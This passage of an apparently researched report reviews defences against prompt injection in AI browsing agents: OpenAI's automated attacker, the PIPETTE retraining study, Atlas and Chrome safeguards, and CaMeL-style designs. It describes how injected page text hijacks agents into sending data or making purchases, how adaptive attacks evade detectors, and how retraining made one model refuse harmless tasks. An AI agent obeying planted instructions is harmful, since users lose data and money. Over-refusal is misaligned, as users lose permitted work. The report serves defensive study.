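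OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that its safeguards would not stop every attack, despite thousands of hours of red teaming. Two months later it described an automated attacker in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker is a language model, and OpenAI uses it in a repeating cycle:

1. The attacker drafts an injection meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as send an email or move money.
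2. A simulator runs the agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the draft in light of that record and tries again, several times over, before it commits to a final version. It learns from the results through reinforcement learning.
4. OpenAI retrains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist.
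5. Engineers use the same records to improve the safeguards around the model, including its monitoring and the safety instructions in its context.

The attacker can learn much more from the full record than it would from a pass or fail result. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's complete reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that hadn't appeared in human red teaming or outside reports.

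By 22 December, OpenAI had sent all Atlas users a retrained agent and stronger safeguards in response to a new class of attacks found this way. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. The update didn't make Atlas safe from other people's attacks, since Zenity Labs demonstrated its hijack of Atlas the following August.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a more powerful attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. GPT-Red trained alongside varied defending models, with each side improving against the other (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train its production models, and credited it with a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct prompt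 injection test between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Direct attacks come from the person typing, while injections in web pages are indirect. OpenAI's results were weaker for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. Two sister models, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. The direct and indirect tests differ, so the ratio between their rates means little, but the sixfold improvement does not measure how much safer web browsing became.

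### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether retraining an agent on the attacks that beat it helps, and whether more attacks help more, and found that this was often not the case. The researchers compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both based on reinforcement learning. They ran each tool against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%.

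The researchers then retrained each model on each tool's collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Imitation trained the model to act on a page with an injection as it had acted on the clean page. Finally, they attacked the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three kinds of attack that were not used in training. Two of these could revise an injection up to about 250 times.

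The table shows how many tasks were hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for a third attack tool, which the researchers built.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
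| Working attacks collected, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. In the comparison with the largest gap, attacks hijacked 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%) with PISmith's collection and 11 (27.5%) with RL-Hammer's. That gap is not statistically significant on a standard test that treats the two groups as independent, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the team picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

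He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Because an attack tool earns a reward for every success, it keeps using a trick that works on task after task. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so rephrasing the same trick can satisfy them. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

To check this, the researchers had a language model identify the techniques in each collection and score how well they accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first two rounds of scoring. The team's own tool added a reward of 1 minus this score for each successful attack, so attacks that succeeded with new techniques received larger rewards. Its collection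 reached about 0.60.

That tool's collections were the largest and produced the strongest defences in every row, so the study is poor evidence that training on more attacks does harm. It suggests that knowing the number of attacks is little help in judging a defence unless one also knows how varied they are.

Retraining can also make an agent too cautious. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of harmless tasks before retraining but only about 16% after imitation training on either of the older collections, possibly because it had learned to stop whenever a page contained something that sounded like an instruction. The full method from He and colleagues avoids most of this loss by teaching the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual words of the agent's output instead of one score for the whole task. On gpt-oss-20b, an open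 model from OpenAI, the method cut the success rate of the strongest revising attack from 92.5% to 10%, while completion of harmless tasks fell by only about one percentage point. However, a small 4-billion-parameter model wrote those attacks, and its instructions were not tailored to the defence.

The researchers did not test OpenAI's attacker, whose attacks may be less repetitive. They collected their attacks against a fixed model, whereas GPT-Red's opponents learn while it does, so a trick should stop earning rewards once they can resist it. But training against varied defenders does not guarantee varied attacks, and in its announcements OpenAI counts failures rather than techniques.

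### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

In the December post that Fortune quoted, OpenAI said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams aimed at people and concluded that it should keep finding attacks early and making them harder to carry out. By March 2026, OpenAI had added that a system should limit the effects of manipulation that succeeds. It says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous when misused. The web is full of sources, so most of the measures below remove a sink or add a check before the agent can use it.

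Atlas users could run the agent in logged-out mode, without access to their accounts, so a hijacked agent could not read their mail or post under their names. It could still give a false answer or pass on whatever the user had typed into the request, and logged-out mode did not work for tasks that needed an account. When Atlas launched, Willison quoted OpenAI's security chief, who recommended logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Trusted sites also contain text written by strangers, as the Reddit attack on Comet had shown that summer. Willison worried that talk of layered defences would create a false sense of security.

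On sensitive sites such as email and banking, Watch Mode stopped the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. This prevented a hijacked agent from running unattended in somebody's bank account. OpenAI describes the requirement as keeping the tab active, but an active tab doesn't prove that anyone is reading it. A user might also miss one wrong click among many correct ones, or notice it too late.

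An agent can leak private information just by loading a web address, because the browser sends the full address to the site and the address can contain that information. This might happen in the background, for instance when the agent loads an image, without the user seeing it. OpenAI explains its defence in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, keeps an index of addresses that are already public. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. If not, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning.

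OpenAI reasoned that an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain secrets from it. It rejected a simple list of trusted sites because a reputable site may forward visitors to another site. The check covers only data carried in the address. It does not ensure that the page is truthful or protect against instructions on it.

Lockdown Mode is much more restrictive. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off file downloads and Agent Mode. These restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker can't bypass them by persuading the model.

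Lockdown Mode protects strongly against data theft, but it does so by disabling the browsing agent. Someone who wants an agent to book a train has to leave the mode off, and OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people. Planted text can still distort an answer, because a stored page or an uploaded file may contain an injection. According to OpenAI's document *Lockdown Mode*, data could also still escape through connected apps or by an undiscovered method. The mode doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI introduced at the same time only mark the features that carry more risk.

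### What changed in the desktop application

OpenAI announced the end of Atlas in July 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the desktop application, which has a built-in browser, or to a Chrome extension. The Atlas test results from the University of Washington, LayerX and Zenity Labs therefore apply to a product that no longer exists and may not hold for its successor.

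Some of the original limits have gone. The agent in Atlas could not download files. In the new browser, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, it can start downloads but may ask before saving a file. The browser also supports extensions, and a malicious extension can take control of an agent.

The new browser is stricter in other ways. ChatGPT asks before using each new website, unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a more permissive setting. This can stop a hijacked agent from taking data to an unfamiliar site, but not from misusing a site the user has approved. The built-in browser also keeps its logins separate from those in Chrome, so the agent starts with access to fewer accounts. This advantage shrinks as the user signs in to more sites, and disappears with the Chrome extension, which works in the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI's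 guide to the built-in browser mentions neither logged-out mode nor Watch Mode, so it is unclear whether either applies there.

Websites can now offer the agent their own tools, such as a function that searches a catalogue or updates a shopping cart. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* acknowledges that these tools bring new risks of prompt injection and data theft. Before each use, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information that would be sent to it. ChatGPT does not support tools provided only by embedded content, so an advertisement in a frame cannot offer one.

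### What a user needs to see

OpenAI has kept user confirmations through every change of product. ChatGPT asks the user before it makes a purchase, sends a message, deletes data, changes account permissions or shares personal information. In tests reported in OpenAI's July 2025 system card, the agent asked before 91% of all relevant actions, though OpenAI thinks flaws in the test understated the rate. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 for confirmations in general, according to Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a third-party summary.

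OpenAI lists the 2025 test among its protections against the agent's own mistakes, and does not report how often a hijacked agent asks the user for confirmation. Because OpenAI trained the model to ask, an injection that can change what the model does might also stop it from asking. A check in the surrounding software, like the one on web addresses, doesn't have this weakness.

Even when the agent asks for confirmation, the request may not reveal a hijack. Suppose a user tells an agent to email the minutes of a meeting to a colleague, and an injection makes it add a stranger to the recipients. The user expects to see the question "Send this email?" either way. To notice the problem, the user needs to see the full list of recipients, or the list of attachments if the injection added a file instead.

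The desktop application comes fairly close to this. Immediately before sending sensitive information, ChatGPT states what it will send, where and why, and asks for approval, even if the user has already approved the website or the whole task. The timing matters because an approval given at the start can't cover something an injection adds later. OpenAI also specifies that instructions from a website can't authorise the agent to share data or take a sensitive action.

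The stated reason is probably the least reliable part of the request, because the agent giving it may already be following the attacker's instructions. The data and its destination are more useful if software copies them from the pending action rather than from the agent's description. OpenAI does something like this when its link check detects that information from a conversation is about to be sent out. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks whether to send it.

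Even a perfect confirmation would miss some hijacks. If planted text leads the agent to recommend a fraudulent shop as the best place to buy a kettle, the user may agree. The confirmation will then correctly show the shop, the kettle and the price, and these will match what the user wants because the injection has already influenced the user's decision.

### Approval by habit

A confirmation also fails if the user approves it without reading. OpenAI rejected strict lists of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". It offers no data for this, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner pointed to earlier research in which people overlooked warnings and grew tired of them. That research gives reason to expect users of browsing agents to approve requests out of habit, but it doesn't establish how often they do. OpenAI's published scores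 measure whether the agent asks for confirmation, not whether the user reads the request before approving it.

How well confirmations work depends heavily on the missing figure, the share of harmful requests that users recognise. In an invented example, a hijacked agent asks before 91% of harmful actions, and users recognise half of the harmful requests they see. Confirmations then stop about 46% of the harmful actions (0.91 × 0.5). If the agent always asked, they would stop 50%. If the agent still asked 91% of the time but users recognised 90% of the harmful requests, confirmations would stop about 82%.

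Ordinary experience discourages that kind of attention. If someone answers ten requests a day and one request a year comes from a hijack, approving without reading saves time and does no harm in about 3,649 cases out of 3,650. Asking before every new website and every sensitive step adds to the number of harmless requests. A designer can reduce that number by letting software settle the clear cases, as OpenAI's index of public addresses does, and by keeping confirmations for actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. OpenAI also advises users to give the agent specific tasks instead of telling it to deal with their email however it sees fit. A narrow task makes it harder to disguise an injected goal as part of the job, and makes an unrelated request easier to recognise.

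## Gemini in Chrome: limits on sites and a second model that checks actions

Google designed the agent in Chrome so that software decides many questions without asking the user. For each task, the browser limits the sites the agent can use, and a second model, which does not read web pages, checks every action the agent proposes. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, shortly before Google released the agent as auto browse. Google has not published figures on how often the defences fail.

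Google uses a version of Gemini, which it calls the planner, to read pages and choose actions. Google trains the planner on known attacks and instructs it to put the user's request above anything on a page, but still treats it as inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. In June 2026, Google (2026) also warned developers of other agents that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. The other parts of the design therefore check or restrict the planner.

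| Part | What it receives | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request and web pages | Nothing; it proposes the actions |
| User Alignment Critic, the second model | The user's goal and data about the proposed action | An action that does not serve the goal |
| Gating function | The task and the proposed site, without untrusted page text | The use of an unrelated site |
| Address check | Web addresses the planner has written | Opening an address that is not already known and public |
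| Detector | Every page the agent reads | Actions based on content it has flagged |
| Confirmations | Sensitive steps the agent is about to take | Any step the user refuses |

For each task, the gating function keeps one list of sites the agent can only read and another of sites where it can also click and type.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Chrome to compare the price of a desk lamp at Shop A and Shop B, then buy it from the cheaper one. Chrome shows a plan and waits for the user to start the task. Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, says that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with those sites.

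The gating function lets the agent read and act on both shops' sites, because the agent has to type in their search boxes and fill a basket. A site that only reviews lamps could go on the read-only list. If Shop A's page contains an advertisement from a site on neither list, Chrome withholds the advertisement from the model, so any injection in it doesn't reach the model.

At Shop A, the planner reads the page while the detector checks it for injections. The planner proposes a search for the lamp, the critic compares this with the user's goal, and the browser runs the search if the critic approves. If the critic rejects an action, it sends the planner the reason, and the planner proposes a different action. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

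The agent then moves to Shop B. If the planner writes the web address itself, Chrome checks that the address is already public before opening it, much as OpenAI's link check does.

Shop B is cheaper. If the user is not signed in there, Chrome asks permission to use Google Password Manager, which enters the password without revealing it to the model. Chrome can save this permission for later visits. At the checkout, the agent is supposed to ask for approval or have the user make the payment. It also asks before opening banking and medical sites, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list.

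Suppose a review on Shop A's page contains an injection that tells the agent to send a stranger something from the user's webmail. The detector may flag the page. If it doesn't, and the planner follows the injection, it still has to propose opening the webmail site. The gating function should refuse, because webmail has nothing to do with buying a lamp, and the critic should veto the action for the same reason. If both fail, the agent should still ask the user before sending a message. Chrome's design, working as intended, would probably have stopped the Reddit attack on Comet, which worked in much the same way.

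### Why the checking model does not read the page

An adaptive attacker can keep rewriting a page until it gets past a detector. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found this weakness in four kinds of defence. All four judge whether text looks or behaves like an injection, instead of checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. An attacker can reword an instruction to email a stranger, but the agent still has to propose sending the email, and Chrome's critic judges that proposal. The page's text also cannot influence the critic directly, because the critic never receives it.

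Parker claims only that a page cannot poison the critic "directly". The critic judges proposals from the planner, which has read the page. Parker describes the critic's input as metadata about the action but does not specify what this includes. If it includes the text the planner proposes to type into a form, an attacker could still have some influence on the critic through that text. If it excludes the text, the critic cannot tell whether the planner is entering a delivery address or a stolen login code.

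The critic also loses context because it doesn't see the page. A "Continue" button at Shop B might lead to the checkout or sign the user up for a monthly delivery of light bulbs. Someone looking at the page could see the difference, but the two clicks may look much the same to the critic. The critic may also veto legitimate steps, such as choosing a local branch, which some shops require before they show a price. Without the page, it is harder to tell why that step helps to buy a lamp.

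Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler, since it only approves or rejects actions. But it does this at every step, so even rare mistakes add up. If it wrongly vetoed 1% of legitimate actions, independently of each other, a task with 30 actions would have about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful veto (1 − 0.99³⁰). Many of these tasks would still finish, because the planner can try another way. Google has not published the actual rate of wrongful vetoes.

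### Who decides that a site is relevant

The same-origin policy only compares two addresses, but deciding which sites a task needs takes judgement, and in Chrome a model makes at least part of that decision. When the planner proposes a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether it is relevant before Chrome opens it. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new site on its own.

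This is the most important decision in the design, because the browser enforces the lists and has no other information about what the user wanted. Once a site is on the list for clicking and typing, even by mistake, the agent may enter anything there that it has read during the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that it was unclear how Google determines relevance and how well the decision withstands malicious input. The gating function is shielded from page text, but an injection can still influence which sites the planner proposes.

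Deciding which sites to allow is easier when the user's request is specific. If the user names two shops, a third is easy to refuse. But if the user asks for the cheapest lamp anywhere, almost any site that sells lamps is relevant, including a fraudulent one. A request to "sort out my bills" could justify opening a mailbox, several company accounts and a bank.

Participants at a meeting of W3C, the web's standards body, discussed such limits a month before Google published its design, according to the minutes in *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). One suggested that the user should grant access to a service such as Gmail at the start of a task, with the agent logged out of everything else. The user would then decide what the agent can access, instead of a model, but would have more requests to approve.

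David C of the NCSC would probably prefer a rule that needs no model, since he advised concentrating on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what a system can do (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Chrome's address check and its list of sensitive sites fit that description. The browser can also enforce the task's site lists mechanically, but a model first helps to draw them up.

### Harm inside an approved site

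Chrome approves whole sites, so it treats a stranger's review on Shop A's page the same as the shop's own text. An injection in that review could make the agent choose a more expensive lamp, add a second item or change the delivery address. The site lists would not prevent any of this, because the agent never leaves the shop. The critic should reject an unrelated item, but an overpriced lamp still appears to match the user's request. The user might notice a wrong address at the checkout, but have no reason to question the agent's choice of lamp.

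A participant in the W3C session raised this problem, using a slightly inflated price as an example. Another replied that site limits could form an "outer envelope" that removes much of the danger, and other defences could handle what happens inside it. On this view, it is less worrying for a shop to talk an agent into buying a more expensive sweater than for the shop, or a stranger commenting on its site, to be able to read the user's email.

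That seems right for any one user, but the first participant pointed out that agents are uniform. A sales technique works on only some people, whereas a technique that works on one copy of an agent may work on all of them. An extra $3 on each of 100,000 purchases would bring in $300,000, and few buyers would investigate a $3 loss.

Data can also move between two approved sites. For example, a user might ask the agent to find an order number in their webmail and enter it in Shop B's returns form. The agent needs to read the mailbox and type at Shop B, so an injection at Shop B could direct it to copy other messages there too. The lists would allow this transfer because the task requires the same access. Only the detector, the critic and the confirmation that Chrome aims to request before submitting a form could then stop it.

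Gemini can also read Gmail through a direct connection, without opening a web page. Parker writes that Chrome separates such requests into reading and writing and checks that they suit the task. Google still advises users to be extra watchful when a chat uses connected apps.

### What changed in 2026

Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). At first, only subscribers to two paid plans in the United States could use it, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*.

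Parker had disclosed that the first version would be simpler than the full design, with the list of sites where the agent could act but not the separate list of sites it could read. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests around the time of the launch, in which Chrome's agent read a frame from another site.

In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites and prevents a hijacked agent from acting freely on others. Google's help page also describes limits on websites and actions. Neither source confirms that Google has added the read-only list, so it is unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated advertisements from the agent, as the full design requires.

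The agent has meanwhile reached more people and more accounts. Google opened auto browse to eligible users of Workspace, its office software, in the United States. In July, Google's assistant Gemini Spark gained the ability to work through Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts and saved credentials, as Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, reported. Auto browse reached paying users in India in October, on Android phones as well as computers, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

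Chrome also marks which pages in the user's browsing history were opened by the agent. This could help someone work out how an unwanted purchase happened, though it doesn't stop a hijack.

### What Google has published about effectiveness

Google measures attack success rates with an automated red-teaming system that builds malicious test sites. The system starts with attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce variations. It prioritises attacks through social media posts and advertisements, which can reach many people, and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as unauthorised payments or stolen credentials. Engineers use the success rates to see whether a change to Chrome has made the agent easier to hijack.

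Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives any of these rates, though Berschadski writes that Google tests its defences to make sure they are "ironclad". Without the rates, a reader cannot tell whether Chrome is safer than Claude for Chrome, how many attacks the critic stops after the planner has followed the injected instructions, or how often the different parts fail together. Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini, so they might misinterpret a request in the same way, although giving them different information should reduce that risk.

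Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches of the agent's defences. According to The Hacker News, an attack qualifies if it causes a harmful action without confirmation, steals sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, or gets past a defence that should have stopped it. Google offers up to $250,000 for a full chain of conventional flaws in Chrome, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. SecurityWeek also reported that Google paid researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and cut many standard Chrome rewards in 2026, but it gave no figure for agent flaws. Even a count of paid reports would not measure how often attacks succeed.

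Outside tests have had mixed results. Chrome's agent refused the University of Washington's simple injection, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner placed it with Atlas and Comet among the more powerful and riskier products. Zenity Labs hijacked Gemini in August, eight months after Google published the design. The design is aimed at hostile web pages rather than malicious extensions. Such extensions could take over Chrome's Gemini panel until Google fixed a flaw that Unit 42 had reported.

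Google tells users that its safeguards do not guarantee protection and that "monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk". It says the agent might make mistakes such as buying something without permission, and that users are responsible for such purchases. But watching every step uses up much of the time an agent saves. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can start up to 200 tasks a day, several at once, and Chrome aims to ask for confirmation before each task begins, which encourages users to approve out of habit.

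## CaMeL: fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

CaMeL is a design for AI agents in which a model writes the whole plan before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Chrome's critic and detectors such as BrowseSafe rely on a model to judge each action or page correctly, whereas CaMeL uses ordinary software to hold the agent to its plan. It has stopped nearly every attack in a standard test. It is less suited to web browsing, because the agent often can't know its next step until it has seen the page.

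In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all 12 published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time (*The Attacker Moves Second*).

### Two models and an interpreter

The design builds on an idea from Simon Willison. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another. CaMeL adds a written program and a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the result, which works roughly like this:

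1. The first model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It knows which tools exist, but it never sees what they return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model that cannot call any tools. The program can require the answer to have a certain form, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planner.
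4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. If the program computes one value from another, the tags carry over. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email or making a payment, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

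The CaMeL paper gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planner might write:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, type=email)
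document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose someone with access to the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model correctly returns the address in the notes, which contain no instruction for a detector to find. In Willison's original design, the agent would then send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, which Willison acknowledged he had not noticed.

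CaMeL's interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows emails only to addresses the user already trusts, the interpreter stops at the last line and requires approval to continue. A policy can also use the document's own tag to block sending the document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

The attacker cannot add a sixth line to the program. The notes might contain an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, but the planner finished the program before the agent opened the notes, and the quarantined model cannot send anything.

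But planted text can still change the title. If the new title names a different file that Bob is allowed to read, all the checks I have described would pass, and Bob would receive the wrong document.

The policy can also interrupt legitimate work. If Bob's real address is new to the user, the interpreter shows the same question, and the user has to check whether the address is right. Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limits that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many requests may approve them all.

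### The guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the agent within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A plan can contain branches, such as emailing the accountant if an invoice exceeds $500 and filing it otherwise. Untrusted data may determine which branch runs, but it cannot create a new one. An adaptive attacker gains nothing by rewording an instruction to the planner, because the planner never reads it.

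Policies provide a separate protection, which depends on how well their rules are written. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that planted false data instead of instructions succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL and 23.1% with its normal policies.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for the security company SentinelAI, warn that an attacker might get harmful text into the request, for instance through phishing. They also note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to the user, who might follow it. They propose additions to CaMeL.

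The interpreter has to track data correctly too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could leak private information. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose tracking rules have machine-checked proofs. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on simulated banking tasks.

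Control-flow integrity can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent fetch job applicants' records and a second summarise them in a request to a third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request, including an instruction planted in the records, as its user's words and sent the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions, so that no planner reads the data.

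### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. The first results are from 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDojo as near zero. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's task completion rate as 67%, an early figure that Debenedetti and colleagues later revised upward.

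*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL again and found the same security but far fewer completed tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, so the result may partly reflect their set-up.

Policy checks seem to account for much of the drop in the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby and colleagues found that switching them on halved that number in the banking part of AgentDojo. Without the checks, CaMeL still prevents planted text from adding steps, but it would let the document in the earlier example go to the false address.

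The planner also has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a description of exactly what each tool returns. They ran CaMeL without policies on five models and found that stronger models generally coped better. On a set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

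The same researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how often attacks succeeded. The average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and to zero once the agents also kept instructions and data separate. The rate varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. These attacks are too weak to show whether CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer, so the case for using it with such a model depends on stronger attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

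### When the next step depends on the page

CaMeL's policies work best with tools that have one clear purpose, such as sending an email, but a browsing agent mostly clicks and types. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that a click at the same spot can open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. A planner that cannot see the page cannot determine where to click, and a policy on clicking cannot distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (March 2026) still listed tracking the influence of untrusted content among the defences that web agents lacked entirely.

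*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program covering every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. At each branching point, a quarantined model reports what is on the screen, and the program compares the report with what the planner expected and chooses a branch. The quarantined model also finds the coordinates of buttons, without showing the screen to the planner.

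Plans become much longer as a result. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that didn't run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured this on 109 tasks that the unprotected agent could do, giving the protected agent five attempts at each and counting a task as completed if any attempt worked. With one attempt, it completed 28% of them. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because a user who wants to book a train cannot usually make five bookings and keep the best one. The researchers also limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps per task, which made it weaker than in published tests.

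The design prevented planted instructions from adding actions, but pages could still deceive the agent. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading page content could make the quarantined model report something false and send the program down a harmful branch, which they call branch steering. For example, an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices might click an advertisement it mistakes for one. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the first, but attacks still got through. Stricter checks also blocked more legitimate actions.

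### Giving the planner more to work with

Later designs recover much of the lost usefulness by giving the planner trustworthy information about each website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes one such agent, called Baya. Before Baya handles any requests, engineers document the operations each website offers, such as searching a catalogue or adding an item to a basket. The planner can then write a program that uses those operations instead of unexplained clicks. If the program fails, the planner tries to repair it using a restricted error report that contains no content from the site.

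Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on simulated websites. An ordinary agent with access to both the browser and the sites' software interfaces completed 66.7%, and one with only the browser completed 55.1%. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the two ordinary agents. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the ordinary agents.

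The engineers built the lists by hand for a few test sites, so these results don't show that Baya would work on an unfamiliar shop. Chow and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only the outcome of a permitted task. A seller could still trick Baya into buying a counterfeit if the user had asked it to buy something.

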